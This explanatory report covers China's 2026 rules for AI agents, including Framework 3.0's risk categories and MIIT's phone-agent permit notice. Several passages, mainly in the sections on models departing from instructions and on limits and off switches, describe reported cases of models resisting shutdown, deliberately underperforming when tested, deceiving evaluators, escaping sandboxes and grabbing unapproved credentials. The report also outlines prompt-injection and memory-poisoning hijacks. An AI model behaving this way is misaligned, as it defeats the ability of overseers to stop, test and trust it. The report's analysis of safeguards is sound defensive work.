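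The 15 July date belongs to another document, the Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which cover chatbots that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. CGTN reported on 10 April, four weeks before the Opinions were adopted, that those measures would take effect on 15 July. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) later confirmed that they had. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, records the human-like measures as adopted on 10 April and in force from 15 July. Its timeline for the Opinions has only one entry, their adoption on 8 May.

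The two documents also differ in form. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) of the human-like measures opens with a ministerial order number (No. 21) and an effective date. Article 1 cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other legislation as its basis, and Article 2 defines which services must comply. The Opinions have none of these. They cite only the State Council's "AI+" plan, which is itself a policy document.

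The Opinions and the human-like measures are easy to confuse. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT signed both, and Latham & Watkins lists the police ministry and the market regulator as the other two signatories of the human-like measures. Item 5 of the Opinions also touches on emotional dependence among children and the elderly. Some commentary has grouped the texts together. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao described new rules on ethics, agents and human-like AI as three developments of July 2026, so a reader could easily conclude that all three took effect that month.

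The Suzhou firm had no new duty on 15 July to classify its agent's decisions. The human-like measures do not cover its agent either, because it does not offer emotional company. If the firm mistakenly worked towards a deadline under the Opinions, it might neglect the emergency plan and network logs that the Cybersecurity Law already required.

### Deploying first and governing along the way

Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", rather than pausing deployment until the rules are ready. On this reading, officials accept that agents will spread before regulation is complete, and concentrate on practical problems such as misuse, social disorder and loss of administrative control. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think American warnings about runaway agents assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". They believe people can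 always restrict an agent by limiting its computing power, spending or access rights, or by shutting it down.

That argument holds only where someone has set the restrictions. An agent with a spending limit of 500 yuan can't ruin its owner, but many OpenClaw users gave it wide access because that made it more useful. Limiting an agent's permissions is a good way to address the risk of losing control, provided the deployer doesn't remove the limits for convenience.

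The CAC's official described the policy differently, saying in an interview translated by Geopolitechs that the Opinions treat safety, reliability and trustworthiness as "baseline requirements for industrial development". The official said governance should leave agents room to develop while keeping them "well regulated". The official also wanted security managed from an agent's development through its maintenance, which would rule out adding safety only after the product is on sale.

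The official was describing what regulators expect of a product, whereas Geopolitechs was describing the order in which products and rules appear. The evidence supports Geopolitechs's account of that order. In June, China Economic Weekly's *“全民养虾”退潮！龙虾“凉”了，但智能体更火了* (2026) found that rules for agents still had to be established, while companies were already installing agents in government offices and banks. Yicai reported that Han Xia, a senior member of an MIIT advisory committee, told a conference in July that the safety governance of networks linking agents needed further work. Tiantan Hospital introduced its agent in the first half of the year, before Beijing announced that it would explore a tiered system.

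Existing law applied to all these agents from their first day, but the hospital had no rule made for its agent, such as a required test before use or a minimum standard for the doctor's second look. Until regulators write one, the safety of its "baseline" depends mainly on the hospital's own doctors.

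## The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and its guidance on agents

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in Jinan on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual Cybersecurity Week. The framework gave some official guidance to hospitals and companies that were already using agents but had no rules written for them. It catalogues the risks of AI in general and recommends measures against them, with a separate risk category and appendix for agents.

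### Authors and versions

TC260 drafted the text under CAC guidance with research institutes, companies and other specialist bodies. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of them, the China Institute of Cyberspace Research and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. The regulator's staff therefore helped write the framework, though a standards committee published it.

A new version has appeared every September since 2024:

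| Version | Main focus or change | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Faults in the technology and risks in its use | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0 (2025) | Wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics; principles for trustworthy AI | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
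| 3.0 (2026) | Separate categories for agents and for robots | Reported cases of models that resisted shutdown, deceived testers or broke out of a test |

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, discussed the framework's new attention to agents in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen attributed it to large models having advanced, since the end of 2025, from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent's online actions can now affect the physical world.

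Version 1.0 already included the loss-of-control scenario, though Wen's summary omits it, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. When 1.0 was released, AI Safety in China judged that it gave substantial attention to the risks of the most advanced models.

The earlier scenarios were about machines that might exist one day. Framework 3.0 also describes behaviour that people in the industry have already reported. The preface says that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond what humans can predict and control.

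### The principle of preventing loss of control

Section 1.5 of the framework, "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", singles out agents' behaviour as a prominent risk. It calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. The last three parts repeat Xi's formula of April 2025, and the aim of human control matches what he told the World AI Conference in July 2026.

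The principle brings the leadership's demand into a technical document but does not divide the work. Section 1.3 calls only for clear and separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) roughly divides the work between government departments, which concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment, and companies, which carry the main responsibility for their own systems. The Cybersecurity Law divides it in much the same way.

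### Four risks inside an agent

Section 2.2.1 sorts the risks of agents into four groups, by the part of the agent where they arise. A chain of 40 pharmacies in Changsha can illustrate them. Its agent answers customers' questions, tracks the stock in each shop, orders medicines from wholesalers and pays for them.

**Identity and permissions.** An agent needs an account or a digital key before other systems will accept its orders. The framework lists stolen credentials, impersonation and excessive authorisation as the dangers. Suppose the chain's IT department gives the agent the purchasing manager's login to save time. The manager can also change suppliers' bank details, so the agent can too. The logs record the agent's actions under the manager's name. A thief who copies the login from the agent's settings can order medicines at the chain's expense. A separate account with only the rights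 the agent needs would prevent most of these problems.

**Reasoning and planning.** An agent with the right permissions can still misread an intention, stray from the intended path or have its goal hijacked. The causes may be limits in its design, a change in its surroundings or outside interference. In November the manager writes, "Don't let us run out of flu medicine." An agent that misreads this as an order to buy without limit will fill the storeroom with medicine that expires before anyone needs it. An agent that understands the request may still stray by buying from an unlicensed wholesaler when the usual one is sold out. An outsider could also hijack the agent's goal by hiding text on a wholesaler's website that steers it towards that company's products. The purchase records alone might not show which of these happened, so an investigator would also need a record of the agent's plan.

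**Tool calls and execution.** Agents depend on outside tools, plugins and interfaces. Attackers can hijack or poison these, for instance by adding malicious code, and the data a tool returns may be false. If the stock plugin reports 600 packets of insulin when the shops have none, the agent will order nothing, even if its reasoning is correct. The framework also lists overload, which can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent that checked every shelf in 40 shops once a second could slow down the tills.

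**Memory.** The framework distinguishes an agent's short-term memory of the current context from its long-term "vector" memory, which stores text as lists of numbers so that the agent can later find passages with a similar meaning. Information stored there can be kept too long, distorted, contaminated with planted falsehoods or stolen. An agent condensing a long conversation might reduce a customer's penicillin allergy to "asked about penicillin". A false note that a wholesaler has changed its bank account could stay in memory from March until the next large payment in October. By then the chain might have deleted the March logs, because the Cybersecurity Law only requires it to keep network logs for six months.

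The dangers the CAC's official named in May, such as privacy leaks, are kinds of harm. The framework's four groups are more useful to a deployer because they show who can fix a problem. The chain can replace a shared login in an afternoon, but it needs the plugin's author to correct the stock figures and probably needs the model's developer to improve the agent's planning.

The four groups are still broad. Earlier in 2026 a major standards body published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats to agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. If the pharmacy chain added a robot to fetch medicines from the shelves, the framework's separate category for robots would also apply. It covers misleading sensors, physical injury, people's emotional reliance on the machine and failures that spread through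 a group of robots.

### Models that depart from instructions

In most of these examples, the agent makes a mistake or an attacker exploits it. Section 2.1.1 instead covers models that break rules to finish a task. Such a model may take permissions or outside resources it wasn't given, or bypass safety measures. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse users' instructions.

A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports. Some models continued with a task after a user told them to shut down, and interfered with the means of stopping them. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some exploited weaknesses in a test environment and broke into real systems outside it to get a higher score. The framework does not name the models, the companies or the reports, so readers cannot trace the cases from it alone.

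Reuters described two incidents from the summer of 2026 that resemble them. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the British AI Security Institute's sandbox, a closed environment where testers can watch a model without risk to anything outside.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 warns in section 2.2.3 that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form the intention to attack and carry out a cyberattack by itself, in severe cases causing a widespread incident with no warning. This possibility is a problem for a policy that relies on early warning. The authorities can warn of a flaw that criminals have begun to exploit, but if an agent turns from a permitted task to an attack within minutes, there is no earlier planning for them to discover. Only the deployer's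 own monitoring would be fast enough. The framework adds in a second box that when restraints on the model, isolation and live monitoring are all inadequate, faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control or interrupt a system and whether safety tests are valid. The doubt about tests affects the rest of Chinese policy, because the May Opinions rely on testing as one of the main safeguards in sensitive sectors. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the regulator learns much less from a pass. Continued checks after launch would help, since an agent may find it harder to tell that it is being inspected during real work.

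### Guidance for deployment and operation

Chapter 5 has separate guidelines for people who develop models, deploy applications (5.2), operate them (5.3) and use them. Appendix 2, the agentic AI risk management framework, is the longest of the three appendices, at nine pages in the Chinese text.

According to CCTV News, Framework 3.0 calls for companies to build safety into every stage of a product, from design and development to launch, operation and retirement. Retirement is missing from the May Opinions, whose list of stages ends at maintenance. Companies should also have internal rules and an emergency procedure so that they can discover a problem, find its source and deal with it.

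Li Yangchun, of the China Institute of Cyberspace Research, described three layers of evaluation to CCTV News. The company assesses its own system, an outside organisation verifies the result, and regulators review it and make spot checks. Testing should be ongoing and change with the technology and the setting, with extra tests in an emergency.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives more concrete examples from version 2.0. They include a way to return to an earlier version during development, checks of third-party tools for vulnerabilities at deployment, and logs and watermarks during operation. The pharmacy chain could combine this advice roughly as follows:

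1. **Before launch.** The chain lists the agent's tools and permissions and checks the stock plugin for flaws. For a month the agent only drafts orders, and staff compare them with their own.
2. **At launch.** The agent gets its own account, a spending limit and a list of approved wholesalers. The chain starts with two shops and writes down who may stop the agent, and how.
3. **In operation.** Software records the agent's plans, tool calls and payments, and holds any order far above the usual amount until a pharmacist has looked at it.
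4. **After a failure.** Staff stop the agent, order by hand and find out which of the four groups the fault belongs to. They then repair it or go back to an earlier version, and test again before the agent resumes.
5. **At retirement.** The chain cancels the agent's account, deletes customer details it no longer needs and removes the plugins.

These steps are an illustration, not an official checklist. The dry run in the first step is probably the most valuable, because it would expose a misunderstanding about flu medicine before the chain paid for any.

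Guidelines that TC260 published in September 2025 could also help with the fourth step. They cover how to classify, grade and respond to AI incidents. AI Safety in China counted this emergency response standard among that autumn's main developments.

Outside verification may be hard to obtain. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told CCTV News that regular professional testing still has gaps in three areas: contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components, and the strength of guardrails. The pharmacy chain cannot realistically examine its supplier's training data, and Li's second layer will be weak if professional testers cannot do so either.

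Warnings from other companies could partly make up for this. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, proposed that industry bodies collect cases and pass incident notices on to security firms and the organisations that use their products. The May Opinions called for this kind of early warning about suppliers but did not assign anyone to run it. An alliance could run it for its members, although a 40-shop pharmacy chain might not belong to one.

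The framework also encourages regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries a new product under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. For example, the pharmacy chain could try its agent in two shops under the supervision of the local drug regulator. The agent would be ordering real medicine, so this kind of sandbox has little in common with the closed environment that Kimi K3 got past.

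### Grading an agent by use, intelligence and scale

How many of these precautions an agent needs depends on its risk. Section 1.2 calls for grading risks by the field of use, the level of intelligence, the scale of use and similar dimensions, and then matching the measures to the grade. It sets no thresholds and doesn't rank the dimensions, and the grading principles are in Appendix 1. The table therefore shows only whether each fact about the pharmacy agent points towards higher or lower risk:

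| Dimension | The pharmacy agent | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | Supplies medicines and answers questions about them | Higher |
| Level of intelligence | Plans purchases and pays without approval, but does not diagnose or prescribe | Higher than a chatbot, lower than a diagnostic agent |
| Scale of use | 40 shops in one city, with perhaps 300,000 customers | Lower than a national service, far higher than a single office |

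On these facts, the agent ranks well above an office assistant in risk, mainly because of the medicines. The agent at the small architecture firm in Suzhou was hard to place in the two tiers of the May Opinions, but it is easier to place under the Framework. It can also pay bills, but it does office work for a single firm, so two of the three dimensions point to low risk.

"Level of intelligence" is the hardest dimension to apply because it could mean either a model's ability or its freedom to act, and the two can differ. The pharmacy chain could limit a very capable model to drafting orders for a pharmacist to approve. A regulator would grade that model low only by judging its freedom rather than its ability. The framework's own examples favour counting ability, since the models that took permissions nobody had given them had more freedom than they had been granted.

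Scale depends on whether a regulator counts an agent's use by supplier or by deployer. If 5,000 small pharmacies rent the same agent from one supplier, each is a small deployer, but a fault could reach all their customers on the same day. It makes sense to grade the supplier by total use across all the pharmacies and each pharmacy by its own use.

A grade should also change over time. Wen described a "dynamic balance" between safety and innovation, with stricter measures when a company finds a higher risk and lighter ones when the risk is lower. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) makes the same argument in English. The chain would have to reassess its agent when it first let the agent pay wholesalers, and again if the chain grew from 40 shops to 400.

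### A voluntary framework that regulators can measure by

No authority can fine a company for ignoring the framework, though China Daily's introduction to the interview makes it sound more binding by crediting it to "the Chinese government". Wen told CCTV News that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law, but compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company.

That is a scholar's expectation, not an announced policy, but it is plausible. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires operators to deal promptly with weaknesses, without specifying what is adequate for an agent. If the pharmacy chain leaked its customers' details, an inspector would need some way to judge its precautions and might use the framework, which the regulator's own staff helped to write. The inspector would still have to base any fine on the law itself. The chain could also cite the framework in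 its defence, by showing that it had checked the plugin, kept logs and limited the agent's permissions.

Wen also expects companies that follow the framework to earn customers' trust, but this seems a weaker incentive. A pharmacy's customers, for example, rarely know which agent orders the medicine, let alone which guidance the agent's owner followed. Large buyers such as hospitals have more influence because they can write parts of the framework into their contracts.

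In a fuller transcript, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that 3.0 draws "red lines" by listing prohibited acts in the download and use of open-source models. A company that crosses one of these lines is legally liable only if the same act breaks a law.

### How seriously Chinese authorities take loss of control

For years senior Party leaders called for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the context suggested they were concerned with national security and sovereign control over the technology rather than runaway machines. Carnegie found the first hint of a change in September 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology.

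Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in version 2.0 a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. According to Reuters, an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked that version's new principle to risks that threaten human survival and to the possibility of AI "breaking loose". On 10 September 2026, four days before the release of version 3.0, AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks and risks where AI and biology meet.

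During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In November, AFP's *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Trump and Xi would try to advance plans for a crisis hotline. That month Xi again called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

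*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), from the newsletter of an American think tank concerned with technology competition, makes the sceptical case. Its analyst Channing Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, whereas the main tension in China is between speed and control, chiefly the Party's control of information, data and social order. The evidence includes Chen Yixin's September article, which begins with political security. Lee also questions whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. Lee accepts that Chinese institutions work on runaway AI, and mentions the Shanghai AI Laboratory's system of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities, but these institutions appear to have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

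Chinese assessments also differ on how urgent the problem is. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a report that very advanced AI might escape control, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. AI Safety in China also reported a more urgent view from a scholar at Tongji University, who argued in 2025 that the state should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. That proposal would make the institutions that Lee considers the most powerful responsible for the risk.

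Lee is probably right about priorities. The binding rules on generative AI impose detailed duties concerning unlawful content, but they do not require proof that a model will stop when told to. China also has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated. According to Reuters, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments instead. Still, there is reason to take the concern seriously, because officials who cared only about propaganda would have had little reason to make a technical framework cover models that deceive their testers.

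### Whether limits and an off switch are enough

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that quotas, permissions and a shutdown can always restrain an agent. The framework's examples test whether each of these controls would work.

Shutdown is the clearest case, because some models reportedly kept working by disabling the procedure meant to stop them. A model can do this only if it has access to the procedure. The pharmacy chain's off switch is unreliable if it is a program on the same computer as the agent and the agent may edit files there. Staff could instead cancel the agent's login at the bank and cut its network connection from a separate system, which would leave the agent no file to edit. The examples support a stricter rule about where to put the switch, but they do not show that switches are useless.

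Permissions, similarly, restrain an agent only as well as the software that enforces them. The models that escaped from tests did so through flaws or careless settings in that software. A quota on the agent's own account would not count resources the agent obtained elsewhere without permission.

Concealed abilities are harder to deal with. People decide how much freedom to give an agent partly by testing it, so an agent that deliberately does badly on those tests may receive permissions that its evaluators would otherwise have refused. The limits on the agent would then work as designed but allow too much.

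Even a reliable switch needs someone to use it in time. An agent that attacks without warning may do damage before anyone reacts, and shutting it down afterwards does not recover stolen data. The framework acknowledges that nobody can repair every copy of an open-source model at once, a difficulty already familiar from OpenClaw.

The experts' view has some support, since none of the cases in the framework's box on unexpected behaviour involves a model that stayed beyond everyone's control. But "always" is too strong, because limits are enough only if they are outside the agent's reach and someone is watching closely enough to enforce them. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported a less reassuring finding about the models themselves in its publication AI Safety in China: safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

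## Agents built into phones: the November 2026 device notice

The company that controls a phone's operating system decides how much an agent on the phone may do. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gained wide operating-system access through a partnership with the phone brand Nubia. It released a preview of an assistant, named Doubao after its chatbot, that could read the screen and then tap and type as a person would. The assistant could therefore operate other companies' apps without their cooperation, and several of those companies objected. In November 2026 MIIT issued rules for phones sold with an agent, including when an agent may use someone else's app.

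### The Doubao phone and the apps that refused it

An agent can use an app in two ways. If the app's developer offers an interface, the agent can send a request such as "find flights to Xi'an on Friday" and receive an answer in a fixed format. Otherwise, the agent can operate the app through its screen, which engineers call GUI automation. This works with almost any app, but it requires a system permission to simulate touches, and Android normally reserves that permission for the phone's own software.

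Within days of the preview's release, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out. Taobao, Alipay and some banking apps also restricted access. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered WeChat's existing security controls. That is plausible, since fraudsters who run fake accounts also simulate touches. ByteDance replied that the assistant acted only with the user's permission and that its servers did not store the screen images. It still withdrew the assistant's WeChat functions, then restricted its use in banking and payment apps, in some games, and for collecting the rewards apps give active users.

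The setback did not stop the product or its imitators. In March 2026 the government's annual work report called for faster adoption of agents and new smart devices, Huanqiu reported. By July the industry expected system permissions, services and users' trust to matter more than model quality, according to *AI 스마트폰 경쟁, 이제는 '모델' 아닌 '권한' 싸움* (2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. China Economic Review's *Agents of the future* (2026) reported in September that Oppo, Vivo and Honor were building agents into their operating systems to revive falling sales.

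On 1 September MIIT approved the Nubia NaviX Ultra, a mass-market phone with the Doubao assistant, for connection to telecom networks. People's Daily called it the first agent phone in the world to receive such a permit. On 29 September MIIT approved three more phones from Honor's Magic 9 series and the STEPX Neo, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026).

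State approval did not end app companies' dispute with ByteDance over its assistant. ByteDance held a 30-day public consultation on a protocol for automated screen operation. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) reported in mid-October that 151 apps had refused, including Alipay and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi.

The refusals probably had different motives. Simulated touches are an obvious risk for a payment app, and a competitive game such as Honor of Kings would suffer if software played for people. The security case is weaker for DeepSeek and Kimi, which hold no money for their users and compete directly with Doubao.

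### What the notice covers

MIIT's General Office published the Notice on Strengthening the Network-Access Management of Agent Terminal Devices on 6 November 2026. It uses the May Opinions' definition of an agent. An agent terminal, according to Xinhua, is a phone, tablet, wearable or other telecom device with a preinstalled agent. This would include a smartwatch that can book a taxi by itself, but probably not an ordinary laptop, since the permit system is for telecom equipment.

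The notice asks for stronger management in five areas. Xinhua lists them without measurable requirements, so the questions in this table are illustrations of what a tester might ask:

| Area | A question for a phone agent |
|---|---|
| Use of permissions | Can the agent read messages when the user has asked only for the weather? |
| Communications | Can it make calls or send texts without the user's knowledge? |
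| Network and data security | Where does a picture of the screen go, and who can intercept it? |
| User rights | Can the user refuse the agent, switch it off or delete its memory? |
| Task execution | Does it stop when it cannot tell which of two buttons completes a purchase? |

Agent developers must verify that their product works with each device and operating system, following national standards. They must also list the compatible models on the agent's settings page, according to Shanghai Securities News' *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026). Compatibility affects safety because an agent that operates a phone through its screen depends on the screen's layout. An agent that learned its movements on a large phone might press the wrong button on a small one.

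### Testing before a phone can connect

China has required permits for telecom equipment since long before agents existed. Under the State Council's Telecommunications Regulations, a manufacturer may not sell a phone for use on public networks until MIIT has granted a network-access permit (进网许可), which follows laboratory testing. The notice adds the agent to what the laboratories and officials examine. National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) gives the main requirements close to their official wording:

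- During testing, the device must undergo a check, under the relevant standards, that the agent and the device work properly together.
- The manufacturer must have the device assessed for the risk of fraud, and its ability to resist fraud tested in advance.
- The device must meet the requirements for "important communications", a term that in Chinese telecom rules usually refers to government, military and emergency traffic.
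- The agent should have a unique identity code modelled on national standards for connecting agents.
- The device must remain the same after it receives the permit as it was before.
- If the device changes significantly, the manufacturer must report this to MIIT and have it tested again as required.

The fraud test addresses the danger that agents could make phone fraud easier. On an ordinary phone, a fraudster has to talk a pensioner through each step of a transfer. If the phone has an agent, the fraudster may only need to get the pensioner to say one sentence, and the agent will find the banking app and fill in the form. A useful test would check whether the agent pauses before a first payment to a stranger, especially during a call from an unknown number.

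The fifth requirement targets a familiar form of cheating, in which a manufacturer submits one version for testing and sells another. It is harder to apply to an agent, whose behaviour may depend on a cloud model that could change while the phone itself stays identical to the one tested. Neither National Business Daily nor Shanghai Securities News gives a threshold for a "significant" change. A manufacturer would be prudent to treat a new model as a significant change if it alters which actions the agent takes without asking the user.

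The notice is a ministry document that ranks below a departmental rule, and it cannot create fines. Its force comes from the permit required to sell a phone. Selling one without a permit is an offence under the Telecommunications Regulations, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. That fine is trivial for a large manufacturer, which has more to lose from being unable to launch a new model. The notice therefore puts more pressure on phone companies than the May Opinions do, although both are formally policy documents.

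### Adding or upgrading an agent on phones already sold

Manufacturers can update a phone's software over the internet (an "over the air", or OTA, update). Without a rule on updates, a company could get a permit for a phone with a modest assistant and, a month later, give the assistant the power to spend money. Shanghai Securities News reported that some manufacturers had released new functions and filed the paperwork afterwards.

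The notice sets out a procedure for such upgrades:

1. The manufacturer submits an upgrade plan to MIIT in advance. According to Shanghai Securities News, the plan gives the timing, the number of devices, the groups of users and the safety measures.
2. The manufacturer carries out the upgrade.
3. It submits a report on the upgrade.
4. MIIT organises an assessment by experts and consults on the result.
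5. The manufacturer may then formally offer the service to users.

People's Daily gives this sequence, in which the upgrade ends before the service may begin. Xinhua's shorter account includes only a plan, expert assessment and consultation before release. The two accounts are consistent if the first upgrade is a trial, either on a limited number of phones or with the new function switched off for ordinary users. For example, a manufacturer that wants its agent to start paying restaurant bills could send the function to 5,000 volunteers, count the wrong payments, report the results and wait for approval before offering it to 20 million owners.

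Such a trial would give the experts evidence from real use, which a laboratory cannot provide. But it would delay good changes as well as bad ones. If a researcher discovers that an attacker can take over the agent with a text message, the manufacturer needs to send a repair within hours, and waiting for consultation would leave every owner exposed. The Cybersecurity Law requires a supplier to fix such a defect at once. It is sensible to read the procedure as applying to new abilities and not to urgent repairs, but the published accounts do not mention an exception.

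The workload could also be heavy. Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, told People's Daily that China shipped more than 100 million smart devices in the first half of 2026. Companies often change their agents every few weeks. If each change needs its own expert panel, either the experts will review it superficially or companies will combine changes into a few large releases, which are harder to test. Zhu Keli, the founding director of the Guoyan New Economy Research Institute, expects slightly higher costs at first and fewer shoddy products later.

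### The app developer's declaration

Under the notice, an agent may not force a call to an app whose developer has not agreed to let agents call it. This resolves the question that arose with the Doubao phone. App stores should get developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether they agree.

The notice therefore treats a developer's silence as refusal. A list of 151 apps that had declined suggests that ByteDance treated silence as acceptance, at least for its own protocol. The developer of a small bus-timetable app may have nothing against agents, but if nobody at the company signs the form, the agent must not use the app.

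What counts as a forced call is less certain. The Chinese verb 调用 is the ordinary programming term for one piece of software invoking another, and it plainly covers an agent that uses an app's programming interface. An agent that reads the screen and taps the buttons does not invoke the app in that sense. ByteDance could argue that the user is operating the app and the assistant is only carrying out the user's taps. But MIIT can hardly have meant to leave out the method that caused the dispute, and People's Daily treats the rule as a general boundary between agents and third-party apps.

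According to Shanghai Securities News, the notice also bars app stores from offering an agent to phone models it is incompatible with. If an agent already on sale is incompatible or has security problems, the store must have it fixed by a deadline or remove it. These rules cover agents from any developer, not only those that manufacturers install. Developers of ordinary apps have no duty to open their apps to agents.

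### Ordering noodles by voice

Suppose a nurse in Nanjing tells her new phone, "Order my usual beef noodles to the hospital gate, for no more than 40 yuan."

The first checks took place before she bought the phone. A laboratory tested the agent on this phone model, and the manufacturer completed the fraud assessment. The agent has an identity code, so the delivery company should be able to tell which agent is placing the order.

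The agent must next check whether the delivery app's developer has signed the declaration. If the developer has refused or never answered, the agent is not allowed to order through that app, even though the nurse has an account there and wants the agent to use it. The agent could suggest another delivery service or leave her to order herself.

If the developer has agreed, the agent next needs the nurse's consent. It needs her location, address and past orders to know what "usual" means, and the Personal Information Protection Law governs their use. Her instruction covers beef noodles for up to 40 yuan. If the restaurant has run out of beef, a lamb dish at 38 yuan would be within the limit but would not be what she asked for. Under the three classes of decision in the May Opinions, a cautious agent would ask her before choosing it.

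If the delivery app sends customers to a separate payment app, the payment app's developer has to agree as well. Alipay refused the Doubao assistant, so on that phone the nurse would have to confirm the payment herself. This takes a few seconds and lets her check the dish, the address and the price before she pays.

Several parties can stop the order or prevent the next one:

| Who | What they can do | When it takes effect |
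|---|---|---|
| The nurse | Refuse the payment, cancel the order or switch the agent off | At once |
| The delivery or payment company | Block the agent or withdraw its agreement | At once for its own app |
| The phone manufacturer | Disable the ordering function on every phone | Within hours, by an online update |
| The app store | Remove an agent it distributes | For new downloads |
| MIIT | Withhold a permit or hold up an upgrade | Before the next release |

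Nobody checks whether the agent orders the right food. If the delivery company has moved the buttons in its app that morning, the agent might place a group order instead of a single one. Agents face countless app layouts and vague instructions. Xiang Ligang, who leads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News that reliability in such open conditions and the security of the system were the greatest difficulties. He would make independent security audits a mandatory standard for network access. He would also have agents do as much as possible on the phone and delete data from the cloud immediately after use.

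### The checkpoint that downloaded agents lack

When OpenClaw spread in early 2026, officials often had no provider to hold responsible for an installation. The phone permit gives them one, because every agent terminal has a known manufacturer that needs MIIT's approval to sell the device and will need it again for the next model. The manufacturer can also update all its phones at once, so a single order from the regulator could get millions of devices fixed.

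In November, Wu Hequan, a telecommunications engineer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, explained how agents differ from ordinary software. The authorities can decide whether a store may offer an app, but an agent changes as it learns and may call other agents, which makes it difficult to establish who was responsible. Science and Technology Daily reported that Wu proposed checks before use, audits of behaviour during use, and records that allow investigators to trace an accident; the notice is strongest on the checks before use.

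The notice does less for daily monitoring and emergency response. Published accounts of it describe no duty to monitor an agent's behavior after an approved release and no deadline for reporting an accident to MIIT. If an agent sends thousands of wrong payments, its manufacturer has to turn to the Cybersecurity Law to find its duties, and it is unclear whether such errors count as cybersecurity incidents.

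A preliminary test also cannot show everything an agent will do when it meets an obstacle. On the day MIIT published the notice, the China Industrial Internet Research Institute warned of agents that looked for more powerful credentials and used them without asking the user. According to People's Daily's report on the warning, this behaviour leaves no approval record and can trigger deletions. An agent might pass the permit test while it has the right credentials, then misbehave months later when a password expires.

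The most adventurous users can also avoid the checkpoint by installing an agent from an unofficial website on an old phone, which involves neither the device test nor an app store. The notice is still a considerable gain because it covers the products that most people will use.

### Security, accountability and competition

Lawyers have disagreed about the declaration since before it was introduced. Ning (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, reported on a seminar at Fudan University about "double authorisation", the idea that an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Most speakers opposed it for everyday tasks, but MIIT's notice, published two months later, requires it.

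The usual argument for a veto is security. An app that receives only a series of touches cannot easily distinguish a customer's assistant from a thief's program. If the thief empties the account, the customer will complain to the bank or the shop. A company that must answer for a transaction has a fair claim to decide which software may start it. The signed declaration also records who agreed, and a developer that agrees can build a proper interface, with limits and logs, so that agents don't have to guess how to use the screen.

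The opponents base their case on users' rights. Zhai Wei, of East China University of Political Science and Law, argued that an agent is a tool and that its actions express its user's will. On this view, a shop that admits a customer has no more reason to reject the customer's agent than their reading glasses. The comparison works well for looking up a price, but less well when an agent can misunderstand its user. Qu Ran, of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, added that consumers' freedom of choice includes comparing products, and that nobody should lose a means of doing so merely because it uses AI.

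Platforms also have a commercial motive for blocking agents, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the advertisements and paid rankings. Two of the lawyers at the seminar, Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, thought commercial interest was the real reason for the blocking and that "security" and "anti-fraud" were often only the public explanation. The veto would be most valuable to a platform with its own agent, because the platform could let that agent shop in its app while keeping out everyone else's.

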